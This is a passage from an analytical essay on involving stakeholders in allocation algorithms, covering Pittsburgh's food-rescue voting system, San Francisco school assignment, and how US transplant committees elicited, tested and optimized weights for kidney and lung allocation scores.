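The test also doesn't show how much the participation contributed. Choosing at random among recipients that were open and took the food gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so evenness alone is easy to achieve. A formula written by one analyst, with points for short trips and long waits, might have done about as well as 23 models on all of these measures, but Lee and colleagues did not test one. The case for the vote therefore depends mainly on whose priorities it represents and what taking part did for people.

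### What taking part did for people

All participants said that 412 Food Rescue's openness to different groups made them see both the organization and the algorithm as fairer and more trustworthy. Eight came to view the organization more sympathetically, some because they had learned how hard the decisions are. One volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could be useful came to trust it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how the models performed.

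The staff had assumed that volunteers mainly wanted short drives, but learned that the volunteers' models varied and that some gave the recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. The staff also discovered that they disagreed among themselves, for instance about whether to favor mid-sized or large organizations. These discoveries are examples of interest elicitation in McGregor's sense, and they came before any votes were counted.

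Openness could also reduce trust. One volunteer saw that the staff's average model gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, the factors that mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair, but she trusted the organization less because she inferred that its principles differed from hers. Her reaction seems as sensible as the others', and an organization that publishes its models should expect some people to react this way.

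The researchers who built the system conducted the interviews behind these findings, mostly with people who had stayed in the study for up to a year. The study had no comparison group, and participants were judging an algorithm that had not yet placed any donations. One donor said he found it fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, a reason that wouldn't apply to the thousands of people who never met them.

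### The people who eat the food

None of the 23 participants was a client of a pantry or shelter. Lee and colleagues gave several reasons. The study's questions were about running the service, and earlier interviews suggested that clients generally don't know their food comes through a rescue organization. Employees of the recipient organizations, who know the clients, could speak for them. For privacy reasons, 412 Food Rescue also had no contact details for clients.

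The practical reason for having employees represent clients is real, since some clients don't have regular access to email or a phone. The argument that clients lack knowledge is weaker, because donors also don't see what happens to the food after it leaves them, yet they got 11% of the votes. A client may not know how dispatching works but could well have a view on whether a poor neighborhood with one pantry should come before a less poor one with none. Having employees represent clients is also risky, because a pantry manager has an interest in receiving food as well as in the people who eat it.

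The recruits also differed from many of the people the service is for. They had answered an email from 412 Food Rescue, and all but one were white. Among the 16 who completed a demographic survey, the average household income was $65,700, well above the median in the neighborhoods that received food. Lee and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned targeted recruiting, including of clients, for a later version.

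### Suggested Nonprofits

Lee and colleagues built the voting system into the software that 412 Food Rescue was using and described deployment as their next step. Dispatchers eventually got a simpler tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which gives them a ranked list of recipients whenever they enter a donation. It grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee and Jonathan Lynn, according to *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* (2024) by Food Rescue Hero, the non-profit that runs the dispatch platform.

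The tool first removes organizations that are closed or can't take the food. It then ranks the others higher if they are close to the donor or haven't received food recently. The description doesn't include models of stakeholders, Borda scores or group weights. Food Rescue Hero wanted to include local data on food insecurity but left it out because some areas on its platform lack it.

The ranking uses distance and time since the last donation, the two factors that the staff's models weighted most heavily in the 2019 study. Donors, recipients and volunteers had put roughly equal weight on everything except an organization's size. They also cared about poverty, income and food access, which the published description doesn't mention. This may simply be because of gaps in the data. Still, the balance of factors in the working tool looks more like the staff's than like the one the groups reached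 together.

The results seem good, but they are Food Rescue Hero's own figures and have no comparison group. Its review of the year's updates, *2024*, reported that more food was going to organizations that used to get little. Ridge, its director of partner success, later wrote in *People Over Algorithms* that sites in the lowest quarter had doubled their number of rescues since the tool's launch. Sites selected for a low count tend to rise anyway, and doubling can mean going from one rescue to two. Ridge insists that people, including clients as well as dispatchers and volunteers, should make the decisions rather than algorithms. The tool gives dispatchers a direct way to do this, but not clients.

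Since May 2025, 412 Food Rescue has also used a language-model tool, RescueLens, to sort the comments volunteers leave after a trip (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025). An organizer had told the researchers that 800 recipients and 500 donors were too many to keep up with. The tool flags problems such as a closed pantry or wrong directions, and ranks donors and recipients by how often volunteers have trouble with them. Leaving a comment is far less work for volunteers than building a model. But none of the tool's seven categories covers a complaint that the food went to the wrong place, so a volunteer who shared the concerns of the one who lost trust in 2019 would have to raise them another way.

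### Disliking all the choices

The Pittsburgh participants could say which of two organizations should get a donation, but they could not say that the question was the wrong one. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) made this objection to preference elicitation in general, using public schools in San Francisco as an example.

From 2011, families there ranked the schools they wanted, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy the rankings as far as capacity allowed. A family could apply to any of 72 elementary schools. By 2018 the schools had become more segregated, and the district voted to replace the system. Robertson and Salehi blame the assumptions that people have fixed preferences over the options, that these preferences contain everything those people need, and that adding up the preferences gives what is best for the group.

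The second assumption is the one behind their title. A family without a car can rank a distant school first, but that won't create a bus route. A council of African American parents wanted good programs in their own neighborhoods, so that children wouldn't have to leave to get a decent education, but parents can't express that by ranking existing schools. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools. Most of those eligible got their first choice, yet many still enrolled in under-served schools. The algorithm had worked as designed, which suggests that a better algorithm of the same kind would not have helped much.

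In Pittsburgh, a client might want evening opening hours, home delivery or money instead of surplus bread, and a volunteer might think that stores should waste less food. Neither view can affect a vote on which pantry gets a donation.

A defender of WeBuildAI can reply that the food is already in the van and has to go somewhere within hours, and that rejecting all the recipients means throwing it away. Voting on a narrow question also doesn't stop anyone from campaigning elsewhere for evening hours. This defense works better for food donations than for schools, where the district ran the system for years and could have changed the options in that time.

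The defender can also point out that participants suggested factors in the earlier interviews, wrote rules and helped decide how much each group should count, rather than only ranking a fixed list. Robertson and Salehi themselves cite the Pittsburgh project as a model of letting people influence a system's parameters, and they accept that eliciting preferences can build trust where people have fairly equal power. In *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024) discuss the related complaint that people in most allocation systems can report which items they want but can't influence the objective once the designer has set it. WeBuildAI's participants could influence the objective within the limits of the eight factors.

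A third reply concerns the assumption about the group. Families ranked schools for their own children, while people in Pittsburgh judged what would be best for others. Judging for others brings collective goals into the vote, but it doesn't settle conflicts between them. For *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (2023), Robertson, Albiston and colleagues interviewed 27 parents and people who helped them in two school districts. They note that people also disagree about how to treat others, and that the method of adding up their views can decide whose views count. The shelter that lost with 54% of the first-choice votes is an example.

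Much of the disagreement is about power. Robertson and colleagues grant that a process like the one in Pittsburgh has worked when stakeholders are well informed and have relatively equal power and resources. But the study met that condition partly by leaving out the clients, who have the least power and the fewest resources. Had they taken part, the process might have been less harmonious and more informative. Their absence is also a reason to be wary of the gains in trust. Robertson and colleagues warn that people who find a procedure fair will accept decisions that go against them, which can legitimize unfair decisions.

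Newer methods may allow options beyond a fixed list. In his 2026 lecture, Procaccia describes generative social choice, which is meant for cases where the best alternative has not been listed. People first answer a survey. In one kind of query, a language model then receives a group of respondents and a number, such as 50, and must produce the statement that would make the group's 50th most satisfied member as satisfied as possible. A second kind of query estimates how satisfied a given person would be with a given statement. Clients of Pittsburgh's pantries could use something like this to propose evening hours, but the pantries would still need to find people to staff them.

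## Donor organs in the United States: asking the public to weigh the criteria

In 2022, the US transplant system asked hundreds of people what should count most in choosing between patients who could use the same donated kidney. Their answers were meant to inform the weights in a formula that would rank patients on the waiting list.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) maintains the national registry and designs the rules for allocating organs. In 2022, its kidney rules sorted patients into categories. Larkin and White (2022) explain in *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* that this was a problem because nobody in a lower category could come before anyone in a higher one, whatever their medical need or likely benefit from a transplant. The OPTN's kidney and pancreas committees wanted to replace the categories with continuous distribution. Each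 patient would earn points for several attributes, and the total, called the composite allocation score, would set the order in which patients receive offers.

### The composite allocation score

The score serves five goals: helping the most urgent patients, improving survival after the transplant, making up for biological disadvantages in finding a match, giving patients fair access, and placing organs efficiently. To build it, the committees had to decide how much weight each attribute deserves and how to rate patients on it, as OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Request for Feedback* (2022) put it. For a patient $c$ and a donor $d$,

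$$\text{score}(c, d) = \sum_k w_k\, m_k(d)\, r_k(c, d).$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of attribute $k$, and $r_k$ is the patient's rating on it, usually between 0 and 1. The modifier $m_k$ changes how much the attribute counts for certain donors. For example, liver recipients who later need a kidney get extra priority under a "safety net" rule, but the modifier sets this priority to zero for the kidneys expected to last longest.

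The committees chose these ratings for the first round of kidney simulations:

| Attribute | Rating |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 1 if the patient is about to run out of ways to get dialysis, otherwise 0 |
| Survival after transplant | Higher for a closer tissue match, and for pairing long-lasting kidneys with patients likely to live long |
| Difficulty of matching | Rises steeply for patients whose antibodies rule out nearly all donors |
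| Prior living donor, under 18, safety net | 1 or 0 for each |
| Waiting time | Rises evenly to 1 at ten years, then keeps rising |
| Distance from the donor hospital | 1 within 50 nautical miles, 0.85 at 250, 0.25 at 500 |

### Turning comparisons into weights

The committees collected opinions on the weights using Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which derives weights from pairwise comparisons. Participants saw two patient profiles at a time, such as a patient without access to dialysis and one who had been waiting for 10 to 15 years. They had to assume that the patients were otherwise identical and rate how much more important one was than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). The kidney exercise compared eight attributes in 28 pairs, and the pancreas exercise compared six in 15.

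Suppose, in an invented example with three attributes, that a participant judges urgency 3 times as important as waiting time and 5 times as important as distance, and waiting time twice as important as distance. Let $a_{ij}$ be the importance of attribute $i$ relative to attribute $j$. The reverse comparisons are the reciprocals, so waiting time gets 1/3 against urgency. One standard way to find the weights is to take the geometric mean of each row and divide it by the sum of the means:

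$$w_i = \frac{\left(\prod_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\right)^{1/n}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{j=1}^{n} a_{kj}\right)^{1/n}}.$$

| | Urgency | Waiting time | Distance | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | **0.65** |
| Waiting time | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | **0.23** |
| Distance | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | **0.12** |

For urgency, the mean is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5, or 2.47, and the three means add up to 3.80.

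With these weights and the ratings above, an urgent patient who has waited one year and is 500 nautical miles away scores 0.65 + 0.23 × 0.1 + 0.12 × 0.25, or about 0.70. A patient who is not urgent, has waited ten years and is close to the donor hospital scores 0.23 + 0.12 = 0.35, and would have to wait more than 25 years in total to overtake the urgent one. So a large weight on a yes-or-no attribute can bring back the kind of hard boundary that continuous distribution was supposed to remove.

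The profiles make the questions easier to interpret than a slider labeled "urgency", because each one describes someone near the top of the scale, but they have to be worded carefully. Four days after the exercise opened, the organizers changed the description of the "very nearby candidate" to clarify that the other patient was very far away and that the organ would need a very long flight. People who had already answered may have pictured a shorter trip.

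### Checking for contradictions

The invented participant was not perfectly consistent. If urgency is 3 times as important as waiting time, and waiting time is twice as important as distance, urgency should be 6 times as important as distance, not 5. AHP measures such discrepancies with a number called $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue of the comparison table. It equals the number of attributes, $n$, when all the answers fit together, and is larger when they don't. For three attributes it has a simple form:

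$$\lambda_{\max} = 1 + t + \frac{1}{t}, \qquad t = \left(\frac{a_{13}}{a_{12}\,a_{23}}\right)^{1/3}.$$

In the example, $t$ is the cube root of 5/6 and $\lambda_{\max}$ is about 3.004. The consistency index is $(\lambda_{\max} - n)/(n - 1)$, or about 0.002. Dividing this by 0.58, the average index for random answers about three attributes, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.003. By convention, a ratio below 0.1 is acceptable.

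If the participant had confused the two ends of the scale and made distance 5 times as important as urgency, the ratio would be about 1.2, meaning the answers would be less consistent than typical random ones. The formula would still produce weights of about 0.27 for urgency, 0.28 for waiting time and 0.44 for distance, which would look reasonable to anyone who skipped the check.

A low ratio means that a participant's answers are consistent with one another, but not that they are wise or that the participant would give them again next week.

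### Who took part

Both exercises ran from January 27 to March 23, 2022. The kidney exercise had 431 participants (Larkin, 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*), and the pancreas exercise had 390 (White, 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Pancreata Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*).

| Group | Kidney | Pancreas |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% | 63% |
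| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 11% | 12% |
| Patients | 10% | 12% |
| Staff of organizations that recover organs | 8% | 8% |
| Tissue-matching laboratory professionals | 6% | 6% |
| General public and others | 1% | 1% |

The "patient" group was small and consisted mostly of transplant recipients and their families, so few participants were still waiting for an organ. The OPTN offered the exercise on its website and presented it at 11 regional meetings and ten committee meetings, which probably helps explain why so many participants were professionals.

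Larkin acknowledged that the overall results lean toward the views of hospital professionals and warned the committees not to treat them as a public opinion survey. The report also presents a version in which each of the six groups counts equally. That version corrects the lean toward hospital professionals, but it gives each member of the general public roughly 65 times the weight of a hospital professional, because the general public made up only one percent of the 431 participants, or about four people.

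### What they preferred

In the kidney exercise, medical urgency won all seven of its comparisons, and difficulty of matching beat everything except urgency. Patients under 18 and prior living donors came next, with participants split between the two, followed by survival after transplant, waiting time and the safety net for liver recipients. Being close to the donor hospital lost every comparison. Unlike the prize judges' results, these contain no cycles, so only the order of patients under 18 and prior living donors is in doubt. In the pancreas exercise, which had no urgency attribute, difficulty of matching came first and closeness to the hospital again came last.

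The groups disagreed more about the strength of these preferences than about their direction. White compared the groups' views on allocating pancreases and found that laboratory professionals strongly favored a patient who was hard to match over one who had waited a long time, while the other five groups favored that patient only moderately. Laboratory professionals see how rarely such patients find a match, so they may be better informed, or they may give this one problem too much weight. Four groups moderately preferred a prior living donor to someone with a long wait, and two rated them equally. The overall result was a tie between a hard-to-match patient and a child. The general public moderately preferred the hard-to-match patient, but that view came from about four people.

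The official descriptions of these differences changed. In April, Larkin reported "variability" between the groups' weights for kidneys. In August, Larkin and White described the same exercise as showing "general consistency". Both are defensible if the groups agreed on the rough order but not on the exact weights. However, someone who read only the August document would have less reason to ask which groups disagreed.

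Some participants objected to the questions. In the pancreas exercise, one commenter called the question about prior living donors unrealistic because patients who need a pancreas are diabetic and diabetics don't donate kidneys. Others wanted to give answers that the scale couldn't record. One suggested offering the kidney to the prior donor first but letting that person pass it to a sicker patient and take the next one. Another, who had donated an organ, had been promised a place at the top of the list and thought that giving them a lower place would be "acting in bad faith". If the OPTN has to keep a promise to donors, it is odd to weigh that promise against ten years of waiting as if both were only preferences.

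### What the committees did with the answers

The committees did not simply put the results into the formula. In January 2022, staff told the joint kidney and pancreas workgroup that the results would not translate directly into the weights for the simulations, as OPTN (2022) recorded in a meeting summary. In August, Larkin and White repeated that the exercise was "not being rigidly used to prescribe weights". The workgroup took the results as a baseline and chose five scenarios for simulation:

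- current policy, for comparison;
- the weights closest to the answers of the community and the committees;
- a version that raised the weight on transplant outcomes from 10% to 40%;
- a version that raised the weight on closeness to the donor hospital from 10% to 30%;
- a version in which closeness counted more for kidneys that are hard to place.

The workgroup simulated tripling the weight of efficiency, which participants had ranked last, to see what happened in extreme cases before refining the weights. In separate public comments, people complained that wider sharing had increased the workload of hospitals and laboratories, and worried that organs would spend too long on ice. Someone could share these concerns and still rank efficiency last in the exercise. It presented efficiency as a patient who lives near the donor hospital, so choosing it could have seemed like rewarding someone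 for their address. Participants might have answered differently if the question had been about kidneys going to waste.

The committees also kept many decisions out of the exercise. Participants couldn't add attributes, such as whether a patient has children to support. They couldn't change the practice of reserving most type O kidneys for type O patients, which the kidney committee decided to keep. Federal rules also limited the choices, because they allow distance to count only as far as needed to place organs efficiently and avoid waste.

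Participants had no control over the rating scales either, and these can matter as much as the weights. For patients who are hard to match, the workgroup chose an exponential curve with a base of 100,000, instead of the base of 100 used for lungs. If both curves run from 0 to 1, a patient whose antibodies rule out 90% of donors gets a rating of about 0.63 on the lung curve and 0.32 on the steeper one. For that patient, the change has about the same effect as halving the weight, however high a weight participants had asked for. The workgroup wanted to distinguish better among the patients who are hardest to match, and planned to check how the curve affected the rest.

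People could raise such issues in public comments, and the OPTN received 66. Some commenters argued about the shape of the curves, and the committees discussed their suggestions. Commenters could therefore address a wider range of decisions than participants in the exercise could, but they had to know enough about the system to object to it.

### Asking the same question ten times

All of this assumes that people have stable views to report. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking members of the public which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients and their details rearranged. After excluding people who had answered fewer than half of the questions, the researchers analyzed responses from 19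 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

One of the hard pairs in the second study consisted of a patient who would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited 5 years, and a patient who would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited 3 years. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterward. People chose the first patient 53% of the time.

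On easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs in the second study, they gave a different answer 12% to 14% of the time. Asking only once is riskier than these rates suggest, because someone who departs from their usual answer at random 14% of the time will give different answers in two sessions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

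Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. The best explanation was that the two patients were close in value. When Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights, answers were less stable on pairs with similar weighted scores. This is a problem for learning the weights, because close calls reveal the most about them.

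The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, and models of different people agreed on about 73%. Part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to only one session. When the researchers simulated a person who always followed a fixed rule, the models still agreed only 89% of the time. Only the gap between 80% and 89% is therefore evidence that people's views changed.

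### Learning or getting tired

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found a similar amount of instability in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, which analyzed 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of up to five sessions. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across pairs of patients, and was higher when the advantages were more evenly divided between the two patients.

The researchers then split the participants at the median by how often they changed their answers and by how much the models of their sessions differed. The 147 people who were stable on both measures tended to rely on fewer factors as the study went on. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many factors and shifted the importance they gave them. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. Because of the median split, the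 group sizes can't be used to estimate what share of the public is unreliable.

It is harder to decide what to do when a participant's way of choosing changes. Someone who starts by considering eight factors and ends with three may have worked out what matters, which would make the later answers better, or may just be tired, which would make them worse. Keswani and colleagues concede that a record of choices can't show which happened, because it doesn't include the reasons.

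### Reasons behind the choices

To learn those reasons, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Half used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that a child who lost a parent would suffer enormously either way. Others counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, which the interviewers had given as the average life expectancy on dialysis. Two thought a patient's children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

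Four participants changed their minds about whether a factor was relevant while explaining it, and six were unsure of their decisions. But when the interviewers described five decision strategies, many people said that assigning weights to factors was closest to what they had done. They could say which factors mattered more but could not give exact weights. This gives some support to AHP, in which people only compare factors, though they must express each comparison as a number from 1 to 9.

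The composite score can represent some of these rules better than a simple weighted sum. A yes-or-no rating can represent the view that having any dependents matters but the number doesn't, and a curve that stays flat for five years could represent the view about waiting time. The modifiers can make one factor depend on another, as in the scenario where distance counts more for hard-to-place kidneys, as several commenters had wanted. But the committees choose the curves and modifiers, and everyone has to share the same ones.

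### How much the instability matters

These studies weaken the case for relying on a single survey, but they don't show that the OPTN's results were meaningless. Participants in the studies had to choose one patient, while participants in the OPTN exercise could rate two profiles as equally important, so anyone who was torn didn't have to pick at random. The OPTN exercise also drew mostly on professionals, whereas participants in the studies had nothing at stake. Professionals may have more settled views, but none of the studies tested professionals or the 1-to-9 scale.

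Averaging over many people also helps. Suppose 60% of a large group prefer one patient, and everyone gives the opposite of their real view 14% of the time. The survey would then report about 57%, which understates the majority but doesn't reverse it. The overall kidney ranking is probably safe from this kind of noise, but a narrow result or the opinion of a four-member group is not. Averaging doesn't correct errors that everyone shares, such as those caused by a badly worded profile.

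Another defense is that a person who wavers between two patients may be indifferent, so either answer represents them well enough. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients are not indifferent to the outcome, and recommend asking important questions more than once when they are likely to be hard to answer. Setting the weights in advance at least prevents one person's mood on a given day from deciding who gets a particular kidney.

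Repeating the questions would be more useful if people heard each other's arguments in between. The staff planned this for the workgroup. They expected discussion to increase agreement, so members would discuss the results and then repeat the exercise. Any increase in agreement might come from better reasons or from deference to a confident surgeon, and having members write down why they changed an answer would help to tell which. The wider community had an online form with room for comments.

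## Donor organs in the United States: simulating the results before fixing the weights

The people who compared patient profiles for the OPTN could say that urgency mattered more to them than distance, but they could not see how many patients would die under the weights they preferred, because deaths depend on thousands of successive rankings. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on this problem with the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that ran the OPTN under a federal contract. They started with lungs, the first organ to move to continuous distribution.

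### What a weight leaves out

The influence of a weight depends on how much the patients differ on the factor it applies to. If the leading candidates for an organ are all about equally far from the donor hospital, closeness hardly affects their order, but if their distances differ greatly, it may determine the order. Even the people who run such a system can misjudge a weight's influence. UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation* describes how staff estimated the weights implicit in the old lung rules by fitting a simple score to thousands of past rankings. Closeness had the most influence, ahead of the medical score. James Alcorn, a policy strategist at UNOS, said many people were shocked.

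The effect of a weight also depends on what happens after the ranking. In this invented example, closeness has the weight $c$ and urgency has the rest. Two patients will die within a month unless they get a transplant. The distant patient has a rating of 0.8 for urgency and 0.1 for closeness, and the nearby patient has 0.7 and 0.9. Their scores are

$$\text{distant: } 0.8(1-c) + 0.1c = 0.8 - 0.7c, \qquad \text{nearby: } 0.7(1-c) + 0.9c = 0.7 + 0.2c.$$

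The scores are equal when $c$ is about 0.11, so the first pair of lungs goes to the distant patient at a weight of 10% and to the nearby one at 12%. A second pair arrives a week later, but it is the right size for only one of the two patients.

| The second pair fits | Weight of 10% | Weight of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the nearby patient | Both live | The distant patient dies |
| Only the distant patient | The nearby patient dies | Both live |

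Neither patient's score accounts for which lungs will arrive next, so the only way to compare the two weights is to follow the waiting list through many arrivals and count the deaths.

Organ allocation is a sequential problem, like managing forest fires. The state is the list of waiting patients, their health and the organ on offer. The action is to offer the organ to a patient. Transplants, deaths and new registrations then produce the next state. The scoring formula, with its weights, is the policy. It has to rank all the patients, not just choose one, because a hospital can decline an offer, and the offer then goes to the next patient.

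### Working back from the results

OPTN committees used to choose a few sets of weights, wait for a simulation and then revise the sets that gave bad results. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, describe a procedure that reverses this order. The committee first debates which results it wants, and a computer then looks for weights that produce them. The procedure has four steps, as Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues explain in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*:

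1. The researchers drew 10,000 sets of weights at random. They ran the official simulator 20 times on each set, using records of 3,326 donated lungs and 6,546 patients from 2009 to 2011, and averaged 47 outcomes, such as deaths and distances.
2. For each outcome, they fitted a model that predicts it directly from the weights.
3. A user names one outcome to minimize and sets limits on others, and an optimizer finds suitable weights within seconds.
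4. The simulator then tests those weights, since the fitted models contain errors.

The formula had six weights, $w_1$ to $w_6$: for expected survival without a transplant (urgency), expected survival after one, closeness to the donor hospital, biological disadvantages in finding a match, being under 18, and having donated an organ while alive. In its simplest form, the fitted model for outcome $j$ is

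$$\hat{y}_j(w) = \gamma_j + \sum_{i=1}^{6} \beta_{ji}\, w_i,$$

where $\beta_{ji}$ is the predicted change in the outcome per unit of weight $i$. The lung project used a more flexible version made of several straight pieces, so that a weight could matter a lot at first and less later. Like the wildfire surrogate, these models replace a slow simulator, but they predict only totals and don't generate individual futures.

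A typical request to the optimizer is

$$\text{minimize } \hat{y}_{\text{deaths}}(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{y}_{\text{distance}}(w) \le 167, \quad \hat{y}_{\text{child}}(w) \ge (1+\alpha) \times 3.96.$$

Both numbers come from the old lung policy, under which the median distance was 167 nautical miles and the transplant rate for young children was 3.96 per year of waiting. By setting $\alpha = 0.1$, the user requires a rate for children 10% above the old one. Solving the problem again for many values of $\alpha$ gives a curve that approximates the Pareto front between children's transplants and deaths.

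The request also included limits on inequality. If $t_i$ is the transplant rate of group $i$, the disparity is the largest difference in rates between any two groups, $\max_{i,j} |t_i - t_j|$. It could not exceed its value under the old policy. This is a useful safeguard, but it allows the existing gaps between men and women, or between tall and short patients, to remain. A policy can also meet the limit by giving the best-served group fewer transplants, without helping anyone else.

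UNOS received the whole procedure as an interactive dashboard. In one published session, the user asks for the fewest total deaths, a median distance of at most 200 nautical miles and no loss for young children. Predicted deaths fall from 1,077 to 932. The optimizer gives weight to only four attributes and leaves out biological disadvantages and prior living donors, because nothing in the request depended on them. A simulator cannot count a promise to prior living donors as a result, so a committee that wants to keep that promise has to add the weight for them itself.

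When no set of weights can meet all the targets, the dashboard returns the set with the smallest total shortfall, after dividing each shortfall by the range of that outcome among the simulated policies. By default, missing the target for deaths by a tenth of its range counts as much as missing the target for distance by a tenth of its range. A user who thinks only about outcomes may therefore still be relying on weights that somebody else chose.

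The fitted models explained 85% to 99% of the variation in the simulated outcomes for weights not used to fit them. However, this measures agreement with the simulator, which was built on the assumption that hospitals would keep accepting and declining offers as they had under the old rules. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) disputes this kind of assumption, arguing that hospitals and the organizations that recover organs respond strategically when a policy changes.

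### Choosing the lung weights

The lung committee's hardest question was how much weight to give a patient's closeness to the donor. For a series of limits on the median distance lungs traveled, the researchers computed the policy with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and plotted the results. When closeness had a large weight, lungs traveled short distances, but more of the urgent patients farther away died. Lowering the weight to about 10% prevented many of these deaths. Lowering it more increased travel distances with little added benefit.

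At 10%, the median distance was about 175 nautical miles, and about 118 fewer patients died over the two simulated years, a reduction of about 20%. The old policy was not on the Pareto front, because other weights could prevent deaths without longer trips. Valapour and colleagues simulated six versions of the new score with patients from 2018 and 2019 and predicted a larger reduction in deaths, of 36% to 47%. They too found that deaths fell further when closeness counted for less.

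The committee chose 10%. The bend in the curve is a sensible place to look for a compromise, but it only shows where extra miles start to save fewer lives. Someone who would accept any distance to prevent one more death would choose a lower percentage, and a surgeon who worries about the condition of lungs after a long flight might choose a higher one.

The committee had also made other choices before anyone drew the curve, including giving equal weight to survival without a transplant and survival after one. The old medical score had counted the first twice as heavily, according to the formula in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026). Valapour and colleagues found that equal weights lead to more transplants for the patients with the best prospects afterward. This choice therefore affects who receives lungs, as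 the weight on distance does, and the 10% curve was drawn with equal weights already fixed.

The analysis was more decisive for children, because the committee already agreed that they should keep their high level of access and only needed to know what weight that required. An informal estimate at UNOS was 30%. The MIT researchers computed the lowest transplant rate that young children could have at each weight, whatever the other weights were. A weight of about 10% was enough to match the rate under the old policy, and the rate stopped rising at 15% to 20%. The committee chose 20%, which left ten more percentage points for other attributes than the informal estimate would have, apparently without reducing children's access.

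Papalexopoulos and colleagues write that the tool turned a potentially contentious conversation into a civil one based on evidence and consensus. That is plausible, especially for the question about children, but they built the tool themselves and did not compare the committee's discussions with those of a group that worked without it.

### After March 2023

The new lung policy took effect on March 9, 2023. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early studies, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no drop in short-term survival after transplant. These changes are in the direction the simulations predicted.

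The new weights probably saved lives, but it is harder to say how many. According to MedPath's *New Lung Allocation System Reduces Waitlist Deaths by 75% Since 2023 Implementation*, mortality on the waiting list fell from 11.2% to 4.1%, and from 34.5% to 6.5% among the most urgent patients. The first fall is 63%, not 75%. The comparison is also with the system in use before 2017, so it includes the effects of that year's reform, which replaced local service areas with wider circles around the donor hospital. Shin and colleagues add that mortality on the adult lung waiting list had been declining for about a decade.

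The simulations were a worse guide for patients with blood type O, who can only receive organs from type O donors. In the MIT analysis, a larger weight on biological disadvantages raised these patients' transplant rate, lowered everyone else's and widened the differences between blood groups. The committee used this result to justify a fairly low weight of 5% for blood type. After the policy took effect, analyses by the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation found that it had disadvantaged type O patients. Shin and colleagues report that the OPTN then adjusted the weighting to restore equity.

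The table in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* shows that the three biological attributes (blood type, height and antibodies) still had a combined weight of 15% before the next change to the formula. The correction must therefore have redistributed points within that 15%. It affected a whole blood group's chances, but someone who compared only the headline weights before and after would not have noticed it.

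It isn't clear why the prediction failed, but the simulator may be part of the reason. It was last updated in 2015, and Shin and colleagues consider it outdated. Their replacement is faster and lets researchers change one part, such as the rule for accepting offers, without rebuilding the rest. The failed prediction is a good reason to keep measuring a policy's results after people have agreed on its weights.

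### Fifty thousand kidney policies

The kidney committee began using MIT's tools in late 2022, after the first simulations of its own formula had shown that changing a weight can have indirect effects. Larkin and White report in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* that, in these simulations, a lower weight on waiting time reduced transplant rates for people who had been on dialysis for more than five years and for Black patients, although race is not part of the score. Participants in the public exercise had ranked waiting time sixth of eight attributes, and those who ranked it low had no way of knowing about this effect.

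The committee then wrote down what each attribute was supposed to achieve, including these goals:

| Attribute | Goal |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of matching | Equal access for all, and as much as possible for patients whose antibodies rule out at least 99.9% of donors |
| Blood type | No loss of access, especially for types O and B |
| Prior living donors and children | High priority, similar for both groups |
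| Waiting time | The longest possible median wait among people who receive a kidney |
| Closeness | Short distances, with exceptions for children and patients who are very hard to match |

It also required that racial, gender and geographic disparities be no worse than under existing policy. Most of these goals are easier to debate than a percentage. The waiting-time goal needs care because an optimizer could in principle meet it by making everyone wait longer. The committee presumably meant that kidneys should go to the people who have already waited longest.

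Simulation also showed that patients with blood type B would lose access under the original rating scale unless blood type had a very high weight. The committee left the weight unchanged and instead based the scale on how many patients compete for each compatible donor. MIT's analysis indicated that this would increase access for type B patients.

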